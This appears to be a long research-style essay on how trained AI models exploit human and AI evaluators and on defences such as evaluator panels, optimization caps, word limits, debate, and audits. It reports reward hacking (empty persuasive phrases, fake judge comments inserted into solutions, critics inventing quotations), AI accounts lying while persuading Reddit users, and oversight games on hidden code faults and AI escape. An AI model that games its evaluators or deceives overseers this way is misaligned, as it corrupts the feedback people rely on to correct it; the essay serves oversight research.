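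One field experiment that Linch describes suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, higher than the 78th percentile GPT-4o reached when OpenAI asked contractors to rate its arguments. The accounts also lied freely, and one pretended to be a trauma counsellor. So AI persuasion can work at least as well outside the laboratory when people have chosen to read the arguments.

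Evaluators have to read what a model writes because that is their job, so they aren't protected by the lack of interest that shields most of the public from persuasive AI. Even people with little incentive to keep talking to an AI often do. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Evaluators also lack the settled views that make voters hard to persuade, since they rarely have a long-held opinion on a question like whether a particular clause allows a landlord to charge a fee.

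The gap between laboratory and real-world persuasion is therefore poor evidence that evaluators are safe. Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of reaching people, holding their attention and changing their views permanently, and a model needs to do none of these to win a favourable rating. In these respects, evaluators are more like the participants in the experiments than like the public.

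Evaluators have other defences. They usually know that an AI system wrote the answer and that their task is to find its faults. Knowledge of the subject also seems to help a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. An evaluator with the lease at hand can also look up the clause, whereas the quiz takers had to decide without searching for the answer.

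## Using many evaluators and several limits at once

Evaluators differ in what they know and what persuades them, so an output that misleads one into approving it, whether or not the model intended this, may not mislead another. Developers can use these differences by having several people judge each output. This helps less the more often the same output misleads all of them.

### How much each extra evaluator adds

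Suppose each evaluator's score is the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ. The average score of n evaluators then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as n grows but the first doesn't, so no panel can bring the variance below ρσ². With ρ = 0.25, nine evaluators cut the variance to a third of σ², as three evaluators with unrelated errors would, and an unlimited number would cut it only to a quarter. In general, n evaluators reduce the variance as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ.

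Errors can be correlated even among evaluators who never talk to each other. If 2% of outputs each fool a random 60% of people and the rest fool nobody, an output that fools one evaluator has a 60% chance of fooling the next, compared with 1.2% for an output picked at random. The correlation between evaluators' errors is about 0.6, so even a huge panel is worth fewer than two independent evaluators.

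Most measurements of ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, come from AI models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

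Better judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time. Strong and weak models rarely made the same mistakes, so adding five weak models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so adding independent judges is only useful if they are also accurate enough.

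For human evaluators, Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of roughly 6 to 12 independent evaluators, however many people are added, which is much better than the result for the AI judges. However, the estimate treats the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so it doesn't count mistakes that most people make, which are the ones a panel fails to correct.

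### Voting on a trick that fools most people

Once training has made a trick common, its success depends on what share of people it fools and how the developer counts the votes. The table assumes that the trick fools 60% of people, that 90% of people approve a good answer, and that evaluators are picked at random.

| Approvals required | Trick passes | Good answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 73% | 99.9% |
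| 7 of 9 | 23% | 95% |
| 9 of 9 | 1% | 39% |
| 20 of 25 | 3% | 97% |
| 51 of 101 | 98% | Almost always |
| 76 of 101 | 0.1% | Almost always |

Under simple majority voting, a larger panel is more likely to be fooled, because its vote reflects public opinion more closely and the trick fools most people. Requiring all nine members of a panel to approve an answer stops nearly all the tricks but also rejects most good answers. A large panel can both stop tricks and accept good answers if the approval threshold lies between the share of people the trick fools and the share who approve good work.

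Once a trick convinces more people than good answers do, no threshold can accept the good answers and reject the trick. If a better persuader convinces 95% of people, for example, adding evaluators only makes the wrong verdict more certain. A panel's protection therefore depends on the share of people a trick convinces, which rises as persuasion improves.

The quiz experiment, in which Claude argued for wrong answers, shows how hard it is to predict a panel's performance from individual accuracy. People were right 55% of the time. If that had been the rate on every question, a majority of 101 people would have been right about 85% of the time. But if 75% of people had been right on half the questions and 35% on the other half, the average would still have been 55%, and the majority would have been right on only half the questions.

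### Experiments with panels

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether training can defeat a panel of AI evaluators. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving it or its evaluator the answers. They based the reward on the probability that the evaluator answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" At first the model evaluated itself. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Its solutions became repetitive and contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

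The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had again learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators rewarded.

This happened under a fairly strict voting rule. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a strong objection more weight than a plain average does. If three evaluators are 99% sure that an answer is correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. A plain average would be 75%. Training therefore favored answers that satisfied every evaluator.

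The result may not carry over to people, because all four evaluators were fairly small language models and people may not share their weakness for empty phrases. The researchers also tested a remedy. When they went back to self-evaluation and showed the evaluator the true answer to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. Even 1% was enough to prevent the collapse, with a slight loss of accuracy.

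Outside information is hard to replace. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a panel's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If nine evaluators each give an answer about a lease a 9, the scores look the same whether the answer is right or all nine missed an error because nobody looked up the clause. Disagreement is a sign of errors that evaluators don't share, and averaging already reduces those.

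*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a group of reward models has a common bias, training on their average leads to the policy that is best according to that biased average, so training optimizes for the shared error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining several reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all of them made similar errors.

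Nobody appears to have trained a model against a panel of human evaluators and counted the false approvals. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 507 people judged claims about obscure scientific and technological developments. Many of them first read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. After reading it, individuals were right about 61% of the time. Majority votes in small groups were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate and answered again.

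A majority vote of three independent voters who are each right 61% of the time would be right 66% of the time, so small groups could not have gained much. The experiment was too small to show how much people's errors overlapped. Nobody had trained the debaters against these judges, and each judge heard the opposing case, which evaluators in ordinary RLHF do not.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, proposes juries of people to judge AI debates. Voudouris also warns, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that combining the votes of jurors who share a bias can amplify the error. Some weaknesses seem to be common among people. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators tended to value dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

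In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six AI models judged whether items were harmful. Without a verdict from a peer, the average reviewer wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items, and a majority vote flagged 43%. After a message from a supposed peer gave the wrong verdict, the average reviewer flagged 87.5% of the harmless items and the majority vote flagged all of them. Voting reduced errors when the reviewers made different ones, but amplified them when the same message had misled most reviewers. In RLHF, every evaluator on a panel likewise reads the same persuasive answer.

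### The case for combining limits

Developers can use a panel together with a cap on optimization and a word limit. The case for expecting this combination to withstand a superhuman persuader has four premises:

1. Exploitation needs a search that finds a trick, a channel wide enough to deliver it, and a weakness that many evaluators share.
2. However capable the model is, a cap on optimization bounds the search, a word limit bounds the channel, and a panel bounds the damage from any weakness that only a few evaluators have.
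3. These bounds combine, so a trick that gets past one limit usually fails at another.
4. Enough signal remains to train a useful model.

If all four held at every level of capability, the combination would be a fixed protection that scales.

### What exploitation needs

Each of the three ingredients has exceptions. Exploiting evaluators takes little search if the base policy already misleads people often, and a one-bit channel is enough if evaluators trust the model.

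Whether a misleading answer has to exploit a weakness that most evaluators share depends on how the developer combines their scores. Suppose all nine evaluators give an honest answer 7 out of 10, while a misleading answer gets 10 from four of them and 5 from the other five. The misleading answer has the higher average, 7.2, although it fools only a minority. Its median score is 5, compared with 7 for the honest answer, so a developer who uses medians would prefer the honest answer.

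A model that has information about who will read its answer can also persuade evaluators who share no weakness, by using a different trick on each person. In the experiment with simulated users, the model learned to treat vulnerable users differently based on notes about their character. A panel therefore protects best when the model has no information about its members and they all judge the same output.

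### Which limits hold at any level of capability

A cap on KL divergence gives a bound that doesn't depend on capability. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if evaluators' errors lie within a range of width M, a divergence of K nats can raise their average error by at most M√(K/2). In the lease example, errors range from −1 to +8, so M is 9. Keeping the best of four answers produces a divergence of at most 0.64 nats, so it can add at most 5.1 points of error. The actual increase is 0.05 points. The bound is valid but too loose to be reassuring on a ten-point scale, and it doesn't limit the error already present under the base policy.

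A word limit caps the number of different messages a model can send, however capable the model is, but not how persuasive the best of them can be. The AI system that had to write at human length still matched coached debaters.

A panel of evaluators offers the weakest guarantee because it limits how much one person's vote counts but not how many people the same trick can fool. Its protection can therefore disappear as models become more persuasive. So the premise is true of search, partly true of the channel, and false of shared weaknesses.

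### How the limits combine

Afrin and Shihab's theory offers some support for combining limits. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, and evaluators' errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any error that affects all answers to a question equally, the panel then overrates the chosen answer by an average of at most

σ√(2(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) ln K).

The panel affects n and ρ, and the cap on optimization affects K. With one evaluator and 256 answers, the limit is 3.3σ. Nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.25 reduce it to 1.9σ, and choosing from only 16 answers reduces it further to 1.4σ. If a word limit also halved the typical size of errors, the result would be about a fifth of the original 3.3σ.

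A panel can also allow more optimization. Under this formula, nine such evaluators choosing from 4,096 answers have the same limit as one evaluator choosing from 16. In practice, the gains may be smaller. When Afrin and Shihab used five AI judges to choose among 32 solutions to mathematics problems, the panel picked a correct solution only 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. The model that wrote the solutions solved only 3% of the problems, so even a perfect panel would often have had no correct solution to choose.

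The formula assumes that σ and ρ stay constant, but training may change both. Afrin and Shihab note that their guarantee can fail when a model keeps training against its evaluators, because its new outputs may produce errors unlike those the developer measured.

Using several limits loses most of its benefit when they often fail on the same tricks. Suppose three limits each let 10% of tricks through. If they fail independently, 0.1% of tricks get past all three. Now suppose that 5% of tricks share some feature that defeats every limit, such as being a short, confident falsehood on a subject where people trust the model completely. If each limit still lets through 10% in total, it catches about 95% of the other tricks, but about 5% of all tricks now get past all three limits, fifty times as many as before. Adding a fourth limit that also lets through 10% would cut the figure to 0.01% if all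 four failed independently, but would leave it at about 5% if the fourth had the same weakness as the others.

Developers could look for a common cause by testing limits in pairs. In this example, 5.3% of tricks would get past both limits in any pair, compared with 1% if the limits were independent. A test on a few hundred known tricks should reveal the difference, although it would miss kinds of trick nobody thought to include.

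Testing limits in pairs can still give the wrong answer for the whole combination. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often all members of a group fail together. Suppose each of three limits fails half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, exactly as independent limits would. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, or never, instead of the eighth that independence implies. Chen found that 67 language models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Developers should therefore test all their limits together.

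### Why training finds the common cause

The 5% figure describes tricks before training. In the example, 99.7% of the tricks that get past all three limits do so because of the common cause. Training against the whole combination therefore rewards almost only common-cause tricks, while the others lose approval and become rarer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

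Suppose one answer in 20,000 contains a trick that always gets past every limit, and honest answers pass 40% of the time. A developer keeps only the answers that pass, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process. Each round makes the trick 2.5 times as common relative to honest answers. After ten rounds, it appears in 32% of the model's answers. The developer's records would show a rising approval rate.

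How far the trick spreads depends heavily on how often honest answers pass the limits. If they passed 90% of the time, the trick would appear in only one answer in 7,000 after ten rounds. Training would also favour the kinds of honest answer that pass most reliably, which would slow the trick's spread. So strict limits are most dangerous when they reject honest answers of every kind but let one kind of trick through.

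A cap on total optimization can limit how often the trick appears even if nobody detects it. If the developer kept the best of 16 answers from the original model and did no further training, the trick would appear at most 0.08% of the time. For a developer who already has two ways of rejecting bad answers, adding such a cap may help more than adding a third way of rejecting them.

### Limits that fail for different reasons

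The most useful pairs of limits have few common causes of failure. The table compares some plausible pairs.

| Pair | What defeats each | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on optimization and a panel | A base policy that often misleads; an error most people make | A base policy that often makes errors most people miss |
| Word limit and a panel | A short but persuasive claim; an error most people make | A confident falsehood from a model that everyone trusts |
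| Panel and occasional checks against known answers | An error most people make; questions without known answers | Tricks that appear only where nobody can check |
| Some evaluators see the model's argument, others only its answer and the source | A misleading argument; a source too long or difficult to search | An error that is hard to find with or without the argument |

The cap and the panel look like the best pair for work that nobody can check, because the cap does not depend on human psychology. They can still fail together if the next base policy makes more convincing mistakes more often. The word limit and the panel are a weaker pair, since both rely on people resisting what they read. The mathematics experiment suggests that where answers are known, checking even a few outputs against them may add more protection than enlarging the panel.

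These are judgments about mechanisms. No one seems to have measured how often such limits fail together against the same trained model.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families in a panel of AI judges did not make their errors independent when every judge received the same prompt. Giving human evaluators different materials may similarly reduce shared errors more than recruiting people with different backgrounds, although nobody has shown this. Developers should also measure how strongly evaluators' errors are correlated on bad outputs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors on bad items than on good ones, especially on questions of fact. Averaging the correlation over all items would make such a panel look safer than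 it is.

### Whether enough signal remains

Combining limits also rejects more good answers. Three limits that each reject a fifth of good answers at random would together pass 51% of them. The experiments with deliberately faulty graders found that randomly rejecting good answers mostly just slows training down. It matters most that good answers pass much more often than tricks do.

By this standard, requiring all nine evaluators to approve an answer works well in the earlier example. This rule passes a good answer 38 times as often as the trick, while a simple majority passes it only 1.4 times as often. However, unanimity requires about 23 human judgments for every good answer approved, compared with 9 for a simple majority.

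Rejections that follow a pattern do more harm. Suppose a fifth of evaluators dislike any answer that admits uncertainty, while only 2% dislike a bland answer that leaves the uncertainty out. If nine evaluators must all approve an answer, the cautious one passes 13% of the time and the bland one 83%. Training would then strongly favour bland answers, even if the caution was justified and most evaluators approved of it. This is a drawback of requiring unanimity to prevent a small group from approving a bad answer.

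A larger panel with a high threshold avoids much of this. Requiring 20 approvals out of 25 takes about 26 judgments per approved good answer, only slightly more than requiring unanimity among nine. It passes 97% of good answers and 3% of the tricks that fool 60% of people. The cautious answer passes 62% of the time, so the bland answer's advantage over it is 1.6 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 under unanimity.

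## Giving evaluators AI help and updated feedback

As models improve, word limits, voting rules and caps on optimization stay the same unless developers change them. AI assistance could improve along with the models, because a more capable model can also help people find faults in its answers. Developers can give the evaluator an AI assistant, or have a second AI system argue against the answer while the evaluator acts as judge. They can also collect new feedback during training, so that a model cannot keep exploiting the same mistakes.

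### Evaluators with an AI assistant

UK AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, an AI assistant might point out that an answer about a lease misquotes clause 12. The evaluator can then check this by comparing two sentences instead of reading 40 pages. But the evaluator must still recognize a real error when the assistant points it out, and notice when the assistant is wrong or has missed something.

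In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the gains on factual questions. Many people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. People did best on these questions when they asked the model nothing, and they sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Their explanation would not account for the gains on Bowman's other task, which involved stories too long to read in the time allowed.

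That strategy helps less as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is equally accurate on those and the rest. If the model is right 60% of the time, the two together are right 76% of the time, 16 points more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the two together are right 97% of the time, a gain of only 2 points. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can, the gain is zero.

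Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, while those who also read short AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the model's score.

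The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so the list made no clear difference. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer, who would have been right 75% of the time.

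Accepting every answer would be useless as feedback, though, because training would then reward right and wrong answers equally. The freelancers' research helped somewhat, raising confidence in GPT-4's right answers more than in its wrong ones, but confidence in the wrong answers rose too. Several freelancers explained that they had concluded the AI was correct because they found nothing to contradict it. Experts looked at the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of the points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

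These results apply to simple forms of help and to models that are now old. The assistant was also the model that had made the mistakes, so it may have been unable to detect them. A developer could use a different model as the assistant, or train the assistant specifically to find faults.

### Debate

Debate gives the assistant an incentive to find faults. One AI system, often called Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. A judge picks the winner, and Bob loses whatever reward Alice gains. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If Bob is as capable as Alice, the criticism improves along with the answers.

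The judge no longer has to discover the flaw but still has to understand Bob's explanation of it, and even that can be too difficult. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

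People seem to benefit from debates, at least when nobody has trained the debaters to exploit them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, about half the participants held a false belief about the topic at the start. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and that group's accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges were right 61% of the time overall but 74% when they were at least 75% confident, so developers could discard the less confident verdicts.

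Rhetoric can still sway a judge who hears both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to make an early claim stick in the reader's mind. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary debate, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. However, training the debaters against human judges, which the researchers did not do, could have made the rhetoric far more effective.

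### Training the critic along with the model

The best evidence that a growing protection can work comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers and stayed fixed during training.

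When the researchers trained the model without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution had them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic, which suggests that the protection worked because the critic improved along with the model. Showing the judge two solutions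 to compare, as RLHF usually does with people, led to faster exploitation than showing one.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering. The model exploited this judge faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for much of the loss, so more debate can partly compensate for a weaker judge.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, even against correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of mistakes she had not made. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. So the critic's growing skill protected the judge only with a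 fixed word limit, and a stronger critic may need a tighter one.

Debate may become more useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Critics will meet this condition on more tasks as they overtake people. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to make the judge's task easier by having the two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that the judge can check.

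### An allowance for human error

Debate usually ends with a question that a person answers, and it can fail if the person answers wrongly. In May 2025, Irving, who works at UK AISI, proposed a version that tolerates some wrong answers even if nobody knows which ones they are. It works as follows:

1. Developers assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, drawn from some specified mixture of questions.
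2. Bob chooses a rule for rejecting questions. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of the same mixture.
3. Alice argues for a claim by breaking it down into smaller questions for people to answer.
4. Whenever the argument reaches a question that the rule rejects, Bob can replace the human answer with any other answer.
5. Alice wins only if the claim still holds after Bob's changes.

To see why this works, suppose Bob's rule rejects exactly the questions that people get wrong, and Bob replaces their answers with the right ones. If Alice still wins, the claim follows from correct answers. Bob may choose a different rule, but if Alice's argument can win against every permitted choice, it can win against this one. An ideal Bob therefore defeats a false claim that relies on human errors.

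Many true claims lose as well. Suppose a claim holds if most of 10,000 equally common questions have the answer "yes", and ε is 10%. If people answer "yes" to 5,900 of them, Bob can change 1,000 of those answers, which leaves 4,900 and defeats the claim. If they answer "yes" to 6,100, at least 5,100 remain and Alice wins. A claim that rests on a single answer, such as whether clause 7 bans pets, fails even if the evaluator is certain of the answer. The larger the ε developers choose for safety, the less Alice can establish, so the need to stay competitive limits how far they can raise it.

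Bob's rule must cover every question that might come up, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff, as the rule. Developers make the copy after the debaters learn the main question but before they start arguing. They ask Cliff whether to reject each question, resetting it every time, and test it on a random sample to check that it doesn't reject too many. Cliff must have thought through much of the argument in advance, which could be very hard. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is unsure how much of the guarantee remains without it.

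### Questions that lead people into error

The biggest difficulty is choosing the mixture of questions. People may be right on 99.9% of ordinary questions but much less reliable on the questions that trained debaters ask them. Suppose they misjudge nearly all leases whose appendices contradict the main text, and make almost no other mistakes. If Alice wins more often on these leases, training will favour arguments that lead to them. Once such leases make up half the questions, people will be wrong about half the time, although their error rate on ordinary questions is still one in a thousand. If debaters ask some kinds of question k times as often as usual, the error rate can rise to k times its usual level. Voudouris likewise argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots.

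Bob's allowance does not fully solve this problem, whichever mixture of questions developers use to measure ε. If they use ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite all the answers about contradictory leases, because such leases are rare in ordinary life. This guards against the errors, but Bob can also overwrite every other answer to an unusual question, including the correct ones, so Alice could seldom prove anything new. If developers instead use the questions that trained debaters ask, Bob can overwrite fewer of the answers to unusual questions. But developers must then assume that people rarely make mistakes on these questions, and a good record on ordinary ones is little evidence for that.

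Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, used an analogy to suggest that the protocol may reject too much. The analogy replaces the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, a problem that no algorithm can solve for every program. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can reject every one of them. Alice then wins only if she could have proved the answer without the oracle, so the oracle contributes nothing even though it is never wrong.

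Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and the analogy assumes that Bob picks the rule after learning which program they are debating. Irving's version with Cliff follows that order. If Bob had to pick the rule first, the objection would be weaker, but he would have to predict people's mistakes on every possible topic at once. The analogy also applies less to claims with many independent kinds of evidence, since Bob cannot reject them all. It is most worrying for original research, where a conclusion may depend on a few unusual judgments.

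### Overseers that fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets harder as a model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games and rated them with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player 400 points behind in a game should win about one match in eleven. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability.

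| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time. The other games have much lower success rates, but a random player almost never wins them. The chances of success fall further as the gap widens, approaching 50% for debate.

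The estimates already include help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the researchers chose the number of steps that worked best. Every step has to succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. In the main debate experiment, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more hidden faults that worked, but these were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. However, Engels and colleagues asked the models to deceive but did not train them to, and the estimates for chains of overseers come from lines fitted to single games. All the overseers were AI models, so the experiments did not measure how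 well people would do.

The gap may also matter less than the overseer's own skill. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using AI judges that did not see the correct answers. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted before training and late in training, with the threshold set so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

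| Judge | Wrong answers accepted from the 0.5-billion-parameter model | Wrong answers accepted from the 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

Before training, every judge accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, which supports the premise that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. After training, that difference had mostly disappeared, and how many wrong answers were accepted depended much more on the judge than on the model's size. If people were like these judges, a fixed evaluator would not necessarily get worse with each generation of models, although an evaluator who accepts most wrong answers is already of little use.

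Wang also compared pairs in which the judges had different leads over the models they were judging. The 3-billion-parameter judge was fooled about three and a half times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though it had a larger lead over the small model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the judge's skill. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the study provides little evidence about an evaluator whom the model has far surpassed, the situation that matters most here.

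### New feedback during training

Developers can also keep collecting judgments while they train a model, so that the reward model learns about the model's current answers. This corrects errors the reward model makes on kinds of answers it has not seen before. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, cite an earlier study by Wolf and others in which repeated rounds of RLHF reduced overoptimization, though each round helped less than the last.

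New judgments from the same people do not correct those people's errors. In the lease example, evaluators give high scores to confident wrong answers, and correcting those scores requires someone to read the lease.

Audits use better judgments for a small share of answers. Wang and colleagues tested them on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A weak reward model usually scored the model's answers. For a randomly chosen share, the researchers instead used the average score of two stronger reward models, and subtracted a penalty if the weak model's score had been too high by more than a set tolerance.

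Without audits, true quality stopped improving while the usual score kept rising. Across four combinations of model and reward model, 41% to 66% of the rise in score did not reflect true quality. The reward model determined which bad habits developed. When asked about things that did not exist, models trained against one reward model invented details at least 97% of the time. Models trained against another avoided answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually by explaining how to look up the answer.

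The researchers then varied the share of answers they audited while keeping the average fine the same. Without audits, independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with heavy fines raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with fines a tenth as large raised it to 71.4%.

This is partly because a rare, heavy fine makes training erratic, since a few answers dominate each update. Frequent audits also remove more of the undeserved score. Even within the tolerance, where there is no fine, auditing removes an average of 0.2 points for each undeserved point when the audit rate is 20%, but only 0.02 when it is 2%. Beyond the tolerance, the fine deducts the same additional amount on average at both rates. Frequent audits also catch new tricks earlier. The model wrote 512 answers per training step, so a trick in one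 answer out of a thousand would come up in an audit about every 10 steps at the 20% rate and every 100 steps at the 2% rate.

Auditing only the most suspicious answers worked about as well per audit as auditing at random, but it may teach a model what looks suspicious. The researchers audited an answer whenever two reward models disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. Random audits have no such threshold for a model to stay under. After training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, an excess of 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits, though the difference could be chance.

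Wang and colleagues used the scores of the same two reward models both to define true quality and to carry out the audits, so every audit was correct by definition. Human auditors would have more time and better tools than ordinary evaluators, but a sufficiently persuasive answer could deceive them too, and they would then confirm the undeserved reward.

### Whether renewal can keep up

Whether new feedback can stop a model from exploiting evaluators depends on how fast a trick spreads between updates and how much of it each update removes. Suppose a trick becomes three times as common between updates. If each update removes 80% of it, the trick ends each cycle at 60% of its previous level and gradually disappears. If each update removes only 60%, it ends each cycle at 120% and keeps spreading. More frequent updates help because they give the trick less time to spread.

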